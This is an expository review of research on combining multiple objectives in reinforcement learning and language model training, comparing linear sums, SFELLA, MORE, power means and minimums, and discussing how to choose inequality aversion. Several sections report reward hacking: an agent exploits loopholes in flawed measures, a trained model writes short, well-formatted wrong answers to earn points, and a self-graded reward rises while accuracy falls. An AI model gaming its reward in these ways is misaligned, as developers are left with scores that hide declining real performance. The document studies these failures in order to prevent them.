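Larger steps generally made SFELLA worse, as expected. In Sokoban it scored about −18 even with the smallest steps, so that world adds little.

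The size of the effect depends on what the rounding hides. When primary values are rounded to the nearest 100, every value between −50 and 50 becomes zero, so the agent can't tell completing the task from wandering about. Rounding alignment values to the nearest 100 hides the damage instead, and SFELLA then scores about the same as the linear sum in breakable bottles and doors. In unbreakable bottles, hiding the damage slightly improves the score, since a dropped bottle there does no lasting harm.

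The experiment shows that an agent learns badly when it lacks information, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds. A threshold also hides differences, but its designer sets it at a useful level, whereas the rounding steps fell at multiples of the step size, whether or not those levels were useful. Smith and colleagues recognise this and expect that tuning the position of the steps would restore some of SFELLA's performance.

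### Food, drink and gold

The other worlds ask an agent to balance needs that never go away. The simplest is a replication of Rolf's original study of MORE. It has three tiles in a row, with food at one end, drink at the other and a gap between them. Each step changes the agent's supplies as follows:

| Tile | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Gap | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 |

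To keep both supplies from falling, the agent has to spend roughly five steps on the drink tile for each step on the food tile. But for a linear agent, a step on the food tile is worth 0.01, a step on the drink tile 0.002 and a step on the gap −0.002. If it is on the food tile, it therefore does best to stay there while its supply of drink falls without limit.

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that Rolf's nonlinear agent learned highly satisfactory ways of balancing conflicting needs, and that their replication had the same result. The linear agent settled on one resource, while MORE and SFELLA moved back and forth. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, MORE spent 56.3% of its time on drink and 10.6% on food, and SFELLA 56.9% and 10.8%.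 These agents kept a record of what they had recently collected, which a nonlinear rule generally requires, but the researchers found that such a record brought no improvement in the four earlier worlds.

Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. It gives 0.1 units of gold per step and drains as much food as the drink tile does and as much drink as the food tile does. Gold never runs down. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE, because SFELLA still gives weight to large gains, but with this drain on food and drink both agents visited the gold tile for only about 4 steps in 5,000. SFELLA did collect about three times as much surplus food as MORE. Smith and colleagues think this is because MORE's rule favors balance at every moment, so the agent wastes steps crossing the gap, while SFELLA's rule allows a temporary imbalance.

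The difference in gold between SFELLA and MORE appeared when gold was worth more. At 1.6 units per step, 16 times the value of the food tile, SFELLA spent 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, for a total of about 413 units, and MORE spent 40.0, for a total of 64.

MORE's visits to the gold tile peaked when each step there was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 units, and fell at higher values. To see why, suppose each visit brings v units of gold and loses a fixed 0.1 points in food and drink, close to the 0.108 units that a visit actually drains. Under MORE, the gold from n visits adds 1 − exp(−nv) points, so another visit stops being worthwhile when v × exp(−nv) falls to 0.1. Under SFELLA, the gold adds ln(1 + nv) points, and the agent stops when v/(1 + nv) falls to 0.1.

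| Gold per visit | Visits under MORE | Visits under SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 1.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 |

The calculation reproduces the shape of both results. When gold is worth little, the drawbacks of a visit outweigh the gain. When gold is worth a lot, a few visits are enough that more gold would add little to the score of an agent using MORE. As the value rises, that agent makes fewer visits but still ends up with more gold in total. SFELLA's visits increase more and more slowly, and the researchers saw hardly any increase between 0.8 and 1.6. They speculate that visits might fall at still higher values. In this calculation, SFELLA's visits never fall, because a more valuable visit always adds more to the logarithm, however much gold the agent already has.

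SFELLA gave up some food and drink to collect gold. Smith and colleagues put the loss at only about 2 units per 1,000 steps, compared with a gain of nearly 100 units of gold. But a supply that keeps shrinking will eventually run out, which matters if food and drink are real needs. The agent's record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so a steady loss of 0.002 units per step never adds up to a recorded deficit of more than 0.2. SFELLA penalises a deficit of that size almost as lightly as a linear sum would. MORE's tendency to collect less gold may therefore be safer, and the better rule depends on whether food and drink can be replenished later.

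Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, compared a modified version of MORE with the linear sum, a ranking method and a method that switches between ready-made behaviours. The other three methods could perform well in a particular world, but their performance again depended strongly on the exact rewards the designer had chosen. The modified MORE performed adequately in every case.

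In their 2022 study of curiosity, Al-Husaini and Rolf used two larger maps, of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 tiles. Moving used up the agent's energy, and some tiles damaged its health. They ran ten trials of 100,000 steps and set C-MORE's priority constants for energy and health at 5. The linear agent took needless risks, while C-MORE explored reliably and maintained its energy and health. However, they set the size of the curiosity reward by hand, and a smaller reward would have given the linear agent less reason to take risks.

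These studies use at most three objectives, so they don't test soft maximin with the dozens that Smith and colleagues intend it for.

### Standard learning agents and bounded objectives

A good rule is also of little use if the agent can't learn to follow it. Pihlakas built nine gridworld benchmarks that include bounded needs, and published results for standard learning agents in November 2025. The map had a usable area of 5 by 5 tiles. Pihlakas trained neural networks with three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps each, and repeated this in 100 trials. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed handwritten rules.

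In the homeostasis tasks, the agent loses points whenever its level of food or drink is too low or too high. The table gives the score of the best-performing learning agent on each task, first when the map changed between episodes and then when it stayed the same:

| Task | Random agent | Best learner, changing map | Best learner, fixed map | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
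| Food with danger tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −169.57 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −164.60 | 16.73 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −166.37 | 16.82 |

The best learners were nearly perfect when more food was always better. On homeostasis they did about as badly as an agent moving at random, and a fixed map helped only a little. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 on food homeostasis in the single trial Pihlakas gave it. Good scores were possible, since the handwritten rules achieved them.

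Pihlakas compared learning algorithms, not aggregation rules, so these results don't show that a concave rule would have done better. The agents also failed when food was their only need, so balancing one need against another can't be the only difficulty. At most, the results show that penalising excess doesn't by itself make a standard agent learn moderation.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading. In one benchmark's sustainability task, food grows back more slowly when little is left. The random agent scored 9.04 and the handwritten rules only 0.64, because the random agent took so long to find any food that the food had time to spread across the map. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, and warns that even one failure in many runs could be a considerable risk in long-term use.

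## Whether diminishing returns protect against flawed measures

The objective values in the menu of A = (16, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (5, 5) are all assumed to be correct, but real measures can be wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it, because the easiest way to raise the number is often not the intended one. For example, a school judged only by exam results may drill its pupils on past papers.

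The SFELLA paper suggests that diminishing returns could limit this problem, because no single measure is optimized very hard if the measures are not too closely correlated and the rule stops any one objective from dominating. The paper leaves testing this idea to future work. If it is right, even someone who thinks the true values should be added up has a reason to use a concave rule.

### Errors in plentiful and scarce objectives

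Suppose an agent finds a loophole in the measure of objective 1 that makes a new option appear to be worth (25, 1) when its true value is (0, 1). The option's apparent sum of 26 exceeds A's 17, so an agent that adds picks it. But its apparent product is only 25, so an agent that multiplies stays with B, which has 27. SFELLA's designers intended this kind of protection.

Suppose the loophole is in the measure of objective 2 instead. The new option appears to be worth (6, 6), but its true value is (6, 0).

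| Rule | Original choice | Choice when (25, 1) is on offer | Choice when (6, 6) is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | A | False option | A |
| Product | B | B | False option |
| SFELLA | B | False option | False option |
| MORE | C | C | False option |
| Minimum | C | C | False option |

The agent exploits the second loophole under every rule except the linear sum, and under SFELLA it exploits both. A concave rule reduces the effect of errors where the agent already has plenty and magnifies it where the agent has little. Under the product, for example, overstating a value of 16 by one unit raises the score by about 6%, while overstating a value of 1 by one unit doubles it.

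A concave rule therefore shifts the agent's incentive toward raising whichever measure is lowest. If the objective behind that measure is hard to serve honestly, the agent has a strong incentive to game the measure. This is worrying when the objective is safety.

Random errors cause a further problem for the minimum, because one noisy measure can outweigh nine accurate ones. Suppose option X is truly worth 5 on each of ten objectives and option Y is worth 6 on each. Nine of the measures are exact, but the tenth is equally likely to be 3 units too high or 3 too low. If the tenth measure is too high for X and too low for Y, the minimum is 5 for X and 3 for Y, so the agent wrongly picks X. This happens a quarter of the time. Using the average avoids this mistake, because X averages at most 5.3 and Y at least 5.7.

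### Missing objectives and wrong exchange rates

No rule for combining the measured objectives protects an objective that the designer left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes that people care about, and an agent maximises a score that covers only some of them. It proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a better score.

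The proof covers any continuous score that rises with each included attribute, so it applies to both SFELLA and the linear sum. The reasoning also extends to the minimum, because the agent can spread the freed resources over all the included attributes.

In one of their examples, the designers of a system that recommends online content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and quality ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A system that maximises their product, or the lower of the two, ends in the same state.

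Diminishing returns in what people truly value can even make it more harmful to leave an attribute out of the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the case where each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. Under some further conditions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete score eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

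Bounded objectives are a partial exception. If the recommendation system had targets of 5 units each for revenue and quality, exceeding them wouldn't raise its score. That would leave room for diversity and well-being, although protecting them wouldn't raise the score either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose other remedies, which don't depend on diminishing returns. The designer can stop the agent from changing the attributes the score omits, or people can keep revising the score as they see its effects.

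An agent can also go wrong when its score includes everything that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. It proves that when the possible states are bounded, a score can rise with every attribute and still be highest at the Pareto-optimal state that people like least. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

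The theorem shows only that such scores exist, and training may rarely produce them. A designer who believes that lopsided results are bad can exclude many of them with a strongly concave rule. But that belief is a judgement about exchange rates, and it could be wrong. If the sum is the true measure of value, maximin picks C, the worst of the three options on the menu.

### Several measures of one objective

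The best evidence for cautious rules comes from a related problem, in which a developer has several flawed measures of the same objective. Language model developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people would prefer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using five reward models is safer than using one.

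The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. The five reward models in each group had the same training data but different random starting points. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. They then generated up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and used the reward models to pick one.

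When the data contained these errors, picking the reply with the highest average score eventually gave worse replies, as judged by the large model. Two more cautious rules avoided this: picking the reply whose lowest score was highest, and picking the reply with the highest average after subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the scores. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger and significantly reduced performance.

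The lowest score works well here because a bad reply succeeds only if all five models overrate it. This advantage disappears when each model measures a different objective. Suppose a program maximises the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score, and finds a loophole that makes every reply look perfectly safe. Helpfulness is then always the lower score, so the actual safety of a reply no longer affects the result. The helpfulness score is accurate, but it can't reveal the error in the safety score. Coste and colleagues' success is therefore a reason to use several measures for each objective, but only weak evidence that a concave rule across objectives would help.

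Averaging can also reduce errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof based on how far a combined reward is from the true one. Gains from training carry over better to the true reward when the two are closer, and averaging several models brings them closer. Other researchers still prefer the worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a method that trains directly on people's preferences and uses the lowest of several reward estimates.

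Both approaches depend on the measures making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the average of J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With five judges and uncorrelated errors, this is a fifth of the variance for one judge. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction rises to three fifths, and adding more judges cannot bring it below a half.

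They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were better. Any rule that uses only the scores, whether it takes their average, product or minimum, must give the same result in both cases. To detect such an error, a developer needs some outside check, such as a program that verifies answers.

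*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example. Four language models, including the one being trained, graded answers to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. This reward was a concave rule that ranks answers in the same order as the product of the probabilities, so diminishing returns did not prevent the failure here.

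### Combining different rewards in training

When rewards measure different things, developers often add them with fixed weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a reward that adds points for correct answers and for grounding them in evidence, and subtracts points for waste. The model can earn the grounding points even when its answer is wrong. Looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, so the model can collect the easier points while its answers become less accurate.

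Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics with equal weights on giving the correct answer, following a format and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three possible points. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

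All three rewards were accurate, so this example shows that a fixed sum can do damage even without a flawed measure.

A concave transform of each reward might not have prevented it. If a reward can only be 0 or 1, transforming it replaces those two numbers with two others, and adding the results still gives a linear sum. Multiplying the rewards would make a difference, because a wrong answer would score zero however tidy it was. But a model that seldom earned all three points would then get little guidance on how to improve.

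A developer can instead apply diminishing returns to each reward's average over many answers, which gives more weight to whichever average is lowest. Yuan and colleagues tested an existing method that similarly favours low-scoring rewards, but it raised accuracy only to 43.5%, still lower than before training. Their own method, which also gives more weight to rewards that fluctuate or have stopped improving, reached 60.7%. The training algorithm mattered too, as fixed equal weights gave 52.5% and 54.3% with two other algorithms.

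Results on other tasks were mixed. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to answer questions with citations, the method that favours low-scoring rewards raised its correctness score from 37.4 to 53.1. The method made almost no difference when the objectives were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which largely improve together. Yuan and colleagues also warn that adjusting the weights doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

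In an earlier study, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate models to judge replies on 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined their scores using seven rules, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and the geometric mean. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the replies of the resulting language models, all seven rules beat a single reward model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

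This comparison used GPT-2-medium, a very small model by current standards. Some of the principles were also strongly correlated, and most rules favour the same replies when objectives rise and fall together. GPT-4-Turbo judged only which reply was better overall, so the test couldn't show whether a rule had sacrificed one principle or exploited a faulty measure of it.

Concave rules did much better in an experiment on drug design. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to alter molecules so that their poor properties improve and their good ones stay roughly the same. They compared ways of combining the property scores under two training algorithms, GRPO and GDPO. In some versions, they first scaled all the properties from 0 to 1.

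| Training | Rule | Successful molecules | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean, common scale | **48.9%** | 0.59 |
| GDPO | Arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | Soft minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO | Soft minimum, common scale | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training with the arithmetic mean made the model worse, while training with the geometric mean or the soft minimum improved it. The reward formula covers only the properties, yet the concave rules also preserved the molecules' structure. This may be because a molecule usually has to stay close to the original to keep several properties unchanged.

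Two features of the experiment favour the concave rules. A molecule counts as successful only if it improves the poor properties without spoiling the good ones, which is close to what a geometric mean rewards. The experiment also includes no arithmetic mean on the common scale, so the arithmetic mean's failure may come partly from badly matched units.

More importantly, the same software predicted the molecules' properties during training and in the final test, so a molecule that the software wrongly scored highly would still count as a success. The experiment is good evidence that concave rules produce balanced results, but it can't show whether they protect against flawed measures.

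### Models that stop balancing

BioBlue (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether language models keep several objectives in balance when they are told accurately how each is doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were given four text-based tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. In each task, the model chose how much of one or two resources to take, then saw its rewards and the new levels.

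Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target. With two quantities, they often started well and then let one go far above its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini took more and more of one resource, reaching 325 units in a single step. It finished nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100, while the other quantity stayed close to its target.

Another task had two unbounded objectives with logarithmic rewards and a penalty for imbalance. The totals started at 110 and 120, and a model could add up to 10 units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave them all to the first objective. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, the units it added earned about 254 points over the whole run, while an even split would have earned about 337. The penalty in the last step alone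 was 460 points.

Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't prevent all failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 and 1,105. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku did better, finishing with 659 and 571.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose show selected runs to illustrate the types of failure but give no overall rates, so their study doesn't establish how common the failures are. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested and may behave differently.

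One of their hypotheses is that this one-sidedness comes from training language models on linear sums of rewards. They suggest that training with concave rewards would make balance the best strategy. They didn't test this, and they offer other explanations for the behaviour. For example, a model might copy the pattern of its own recent actions, or fall back on maximising when it is uncertain.

The study provides little evidence about Goodhart's law, because the measures were accurate and the rewards already had diminishing returns. It does show a separate weakness in the case for concave rules. A model may still not follow such a rule even when it is told the rule and shown its rewards at every step.

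### A test of the claim

An experiment combining parts of these studies could settle the question. Researchers would choose objectives that conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. They would score each objective with a small reward model during training and use a more accurate measure, such as careful human ratings, only for grading. They would train copies of one language model under a linear sum, a geometric mean, SFELLA and the minimum, keeping the scales and training algorithm the same, and grade each copy repeatedly during training.

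The linear sum should have well-chosen weights, because more weight on alignment was enough to produce careful behaviour in the gridworlds. Beating a badly weighted sum would therefore prove little. Testing a version of the sum with adaptive weights would show whether any benefit requires a concave rule.

The researchers should also plant known flaws in the measures. In some runs the flawed measure would be for an objective that is easy for the model to improve, and in others for one that is hard. If the false options on the menu are a good guide, concave rules will limit the damage when the flaw is in the easy objective's measure and increase it when the flaw is in the hard one's. Leaving an objective out of the reward altogether would test whether the protection that Gao and colleagues saw for molecular structure is more than a coincidence. The claim that diminishing returns protect against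 flawed measures would pass if, wherever the flaw was, the accurate measures kept improving under a concave rule after they had begun to fall under the best linear sum.

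## Ways to choose a point on the spectrum

A designer who wants to favour the worst-served objective still has to decide how strongly. With power means, the designer does this by choosing p, which is 1 for the ordinary average, 0 for the geometric mean and minus infinity for the minimum. Few people could say whether they want p to be 0 or −1, so designers need indirect ways to find out. They can ask about a single trade, work out p from past decisions, or offer a short list of policies that covers every p. They can also leave p undecided and have the agent consult someone when its value makes a difference.

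### Asking about a trade

Suppose one objective stands at twice the level of another. How many units of the better-served objective would you give up to gain one unit of the worse-served one? Under a power mean, the exchange rate for small changes is (x₁/x₂)^(1−p). When the ratio of the levels is 2, an answer of r units therefore means that r = 2^(1−p), or

p = 1 − log₂(r)

On the menu of A = (16, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (5, 5), three possible answers lead to three different choices:

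| Units given up | p | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 | B |
| 4 | −1 | C |

The choice switches from A to B when the answer reaches about 1.6, and from B to C at about 2.4, so a rough answer can be enough.

The question works only if one unit is small compared with the levels. Someone who ranks options by their product and starts at (4, 2) would give up at most 1.33 units of objective 1 to raise objective 2 to 3, because 2.67 × 3 = 8. The formula would convert that answer to a p of about 0.6, which ranks A first, although B has the higher product. At (200, 100), the same person would give up at most 1.98 units to raise objective 2 by one, which gives nearly the right p.

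A person may also think that one objective matters more at every level. Suppose someone adds up the objectives but counts each unit of safety twice. They answer 2, so the formula gives p = 0, which favors B, even though their own rule favors A by 18 points to 15. The designer can catch this error by asking the same question when both objectives are at the same level, where p has no effect and the answer depends only on the weight. This person answers 2 again, and dividing the first answer by the second gives 1, so p = 1.

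Another check is to double both levels. Under a power mean, the rate depends on the ratio between the levels, so someone who answers 2 at (10, 5) should also answer 2 at (20, 10). Under the exponential soft minimum, it depends on the difference, so the answer should rise to 4. Some people will fit neither pattern. Someone who needs 8 units of safety, for example, might give up a lot at (10, 5) and almost nothing at (20, 10). A threshold would describe them better than any value of p.

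The trade question also works only if both scales have a real zero, because otherwise "twice the level" has no meaning. If the designer moves both zero points down by 5, (10, 5) becomes (15, 10). The same person still gives up 2 units, but the ratio of the levels is now 1.5, and p is −0.71 instead of 0. A value of p that suits one pair of scales therefore can't be used for another.

### What economists and governments assume

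Economists who study incomes ask about the same number, usually expressed as Anthony Atkinson's inequality aversion, ε, which equals 1 − p. A common way to ask about it is Arthur Okun's leaky bucket, which carries money from a richer person to a poorer one but loses some on the way. How much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile?

Suppose the richer person has twice the poorer person's income and gives up £1. If ε is 1, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 50p reaches the poorer person. If ε is 2, 25p is enough. Someone who would accept a leak of up to 60p needs only 40p to arrive, so r is 2.5 and ε is about 1.3.

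Governments need such a number when they compare benefits to people with different incomes, or to the present generation and a richer future one. They call it the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption. If it is 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the United Kingdom, the same as in 2003, although it also lists two higher estimates. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated 1.3 in 2008 from surveys of happiness, and Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated 1.5 in 2018 by combining several methods.

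In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommended raising the value to 1.25. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget chose 1.4 in 2023. Its guidance weighted benefits and costs by income, so a dollar for a group with half the median income counted about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for a group at the median.

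| Source | ε | p | Units given up when one level is double | Choice on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | B |
| Freeman and Groom | 1.25 | −0.25 | 2.4 | B |
| Layard and colleagues | 1.3 | −0.3 | 2.5 | C |
| US guidance of 2023 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 | C |
| Groom and Maddison | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.8 | C |

The choice changes within this narrow range of values. At 1.25, B beats C by only 5.004 to 5. The gap between the values also matters more when inequality is greater. If one person has ten times another's income, a pound is worth 10 times as much to the poorer person at the lowest value in the table and about 32 times as much at the highest.

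The American number was part of guidance that the Biden administration completed in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, according to Robinson, a Harvard researcher on benefit-cost analysis. That April, the budget office's new director revoked a companion circular with the same weights and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

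Part of the dispute is whether one official number can represent a whole society. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the weights treat everyone as having the same utility function, and warns that applying them to property losses could be very wasteful. With a value of 1.4, an agency would rather prevent a $1 loss to a group with half the median income than a $2.60 loss to a group at the median.

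Freeman and Groom treat the number as a public judgement, not a fact about any typical person's preferences. They would weigh evidence from markets, taxes, experiments, well-being surveys and expert opinion, without basing the choice on any one source alone. They place 1.25 near the centre of expert judgement but grant that reasonable people will still disagree, and the Treasury is free to reject that value.

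A designer should be careful about reusing any of these values. Layard's estimate measures how quickly extra income stops making people happier, so it doesn't suit objectives whose values already measure well-being. Money also has an obvious unit and zero point, which a safety score out of 10 lacks. Evidence about incomes can suggest how strongly people want to favour the worse-off, but not how much helpfulness a designer should give up for safety.

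### Learning from past decisions

Past decisions may be better evidence of p than answers to hypothetical questions, because they had consequences and people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly. If a committee once chose B over A, its p is below about 0.34. If it also chose B over C, its p is above about −0.26. A choice between B and (5.2, 5.2) would then show whether its p is in the upper or lower half of that range, because B's geometric mean, which corresponds to p = 0, is almost exactly 5.2.

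*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) works out how many examples a program needs to learn a power mean in this way. The paper assumes that a policymaker's decisions affect d people and that the program is given the value of each option to each person. In one version, the program also receives the policymaker's score for every option, while in the other it receives only which of two options the policymaker preferred.

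Scores are the more informative of the two. Unless everyone gets the same amount, a power mean rises with p, so one exact score is enough to determine p if the program knows each person's weight. For example, a committee that considers (9, 3) as good as 4.5 for each person has a p of −1. If the scores are noisy, the program needs more examples, but the number doesn't grow with d.

With pairwise choices, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of d, the number of people. With many people, the preference between two options can switch back and forth as p rises, so one choice may leave several separate ranges of p open. If the program must also learn each person's weight, it needs roughly d times as many choices. If each recorded choice has a probability ρ of being wrong, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of the choices are wrong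 and 25 when two fifths are.

These bounds show how the need for data grows, but they are too loose for estimating how much is enough. Even in the simplest case, two people with equal weights, the formula requires about 1.6 million comparisons for 95% confidence that the learned rule's error rate in predicting choices is at most 10 percentage points higher than the best power mean's.

Pardeshi and colleagues also ran simulations based on an American charity that passes donated food to hundreds of organisations. Earlier researchers had modelled what 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members wanted, using features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p and random weights, generated noisy scores or choices from them, and tested whether a program could recover p and the weights from that data. The program tried many values of p and found the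 best weights for each.

With scores and a true p of 2.72, the program's estimate got closer to the true value as the data grew and the noise fell. With pairwise choices and a true p of −1.62, its estimates of p varied more, although it still predicted choices well when there was plenty of data and not too much noise. Pardeshi and colleagues suspect that changes in p affect the program's errors less when p is negative. The second result is more relevant here, because a p above 1 favours the best-off, which none of the main views recommends. But the instability may do little harm, since on the menu, for example, p = −1 and p = −2 both lead to C.

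Real policymakers may not use a power mean, as the simulated one did. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of American health officials deciding during the Covid-19 pandemic whether to close schools, which protected vulnerable people but harmed pupils and parents. A program could fit a power mean to those decisions even if political pressure had shaped them. The result might help to reveal whose interests the officials neglected, but an agent that imitated them would repeat the neglect. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that using only power means reduces this danger, but the protection is weak because their power means can give a person a weight of zero.

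The method depends less on the choice of units than the trade question does, though the zero points still have to be right. If the program learns the weights, it can correct for one person's larger unit by adjusting that person's weight, without changing p. But the weights then reflect units as well as importance, so they don't reliably show who mattered most.

Learning from choices also assumes that people always have a preference. When someone can't decide between two options, developers commonly discard the comparison. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep it and treat indecision as evidence that the objectives conflict. Their expert can say that one option is better, that the two are equal or that they are incomparable, and the program learns a separate utility for each objective.

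This makes learning harder. The expert should often answer "incomparable" when two options conflict strongly, in either order, and rarely when they are nearly identical. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these properties, and similar ones for the other answers, has a convex loss function. The loss measures how badly the model fits the expert's answers. If it isn't convex, a program that improves the fit in small steps can get stuck at a poor one. Even with a perfect fit, the designer would have several utilities but no p, so someone would still have to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies.

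### Offering a short list

People may find it easier to choose between finished policies than to answer questions about trade-offs. The full Pareto-optimal set is usually too large to show them, so Kim and colleagues developed an algorithm that produces a shorter list. For every p up to 1, the list contains a policy that scores at least a fraction α of the best possible score for that p. The designer chooses α, for example 0.9.

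The algorithm starts at p = −ln(N)/ln(1/α), where N is the number of objectives. At that point the power mean is so close to the minimum that the best policy is also good enough for every lower p. The algorithm then uses repeated halving to find a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough. It doesn't have to check every value in between, because a policy's score never falls as p rises. If the policy's score at the bottom of a range is at least α times the best score at the top, it is good enough throughout. The algorithm adds the best policy for the p at the top to its set, then repeats the search from there until p reaches 1.

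With α = 0.9, the menu gives a starting p of about −6.6, where C is best. The search next stops at about 0.29 and adds B, then at about 0.47 and adds A, the last remaining option.

Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list is at most proportional to

ln(κ)/ln(1/α)

where κ is the largest possible reward at any step divided by the smallest. The number of objectives doesn't appear in this bound. If κ is 10 and α is 0.9, their proof allows about 45 policies, but none of the lists in their tests had more than 10.

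One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health information to mothers in weekly automated calls. Its health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week to keep them engaged, and a policy decides whom they call. Kim and colleagues simulated 12 weeks with 2,100 women and chose from 200 policies that they had prepared in advance, with different priorities between groups. The other tests involved dividing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a simulated taxi serving four routes. The table shows each list's score as a fraction of the best available, at the p where the list does worst:

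| Policies on the list | Health calls | Disaster aid | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.97 |

In the health problem, one well-chosen policy was nearly enough, while a policy picked at random averaged 0.479. In the taxi problem, it took three policies to get above 0.9, and with eight the result fell back to 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute that drop to randomness in training, since the program doesn't always find the best policy for a given p.

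The search can take a lot of computation. For the taxi, building a list of three policies required finding the best policy for 44 values of p. Kim and colleagues also tested a less demanding method, which places each new p where the current list seems weakest. It needed the best policy for only three values of p and reached 0.92 instead of 0.97.

A list like this can show that the choice of p makes little difference, which is useful to know before spending time on surveys. But policies on a high-scoring list can still affect people differently. In the health problem, the three policies listed by Kim and colleagues have different effects on women of different ages and levels of education. On the menu, C has 96% of B's geometric mean but only slightly more than half as much of objective 1 as B.

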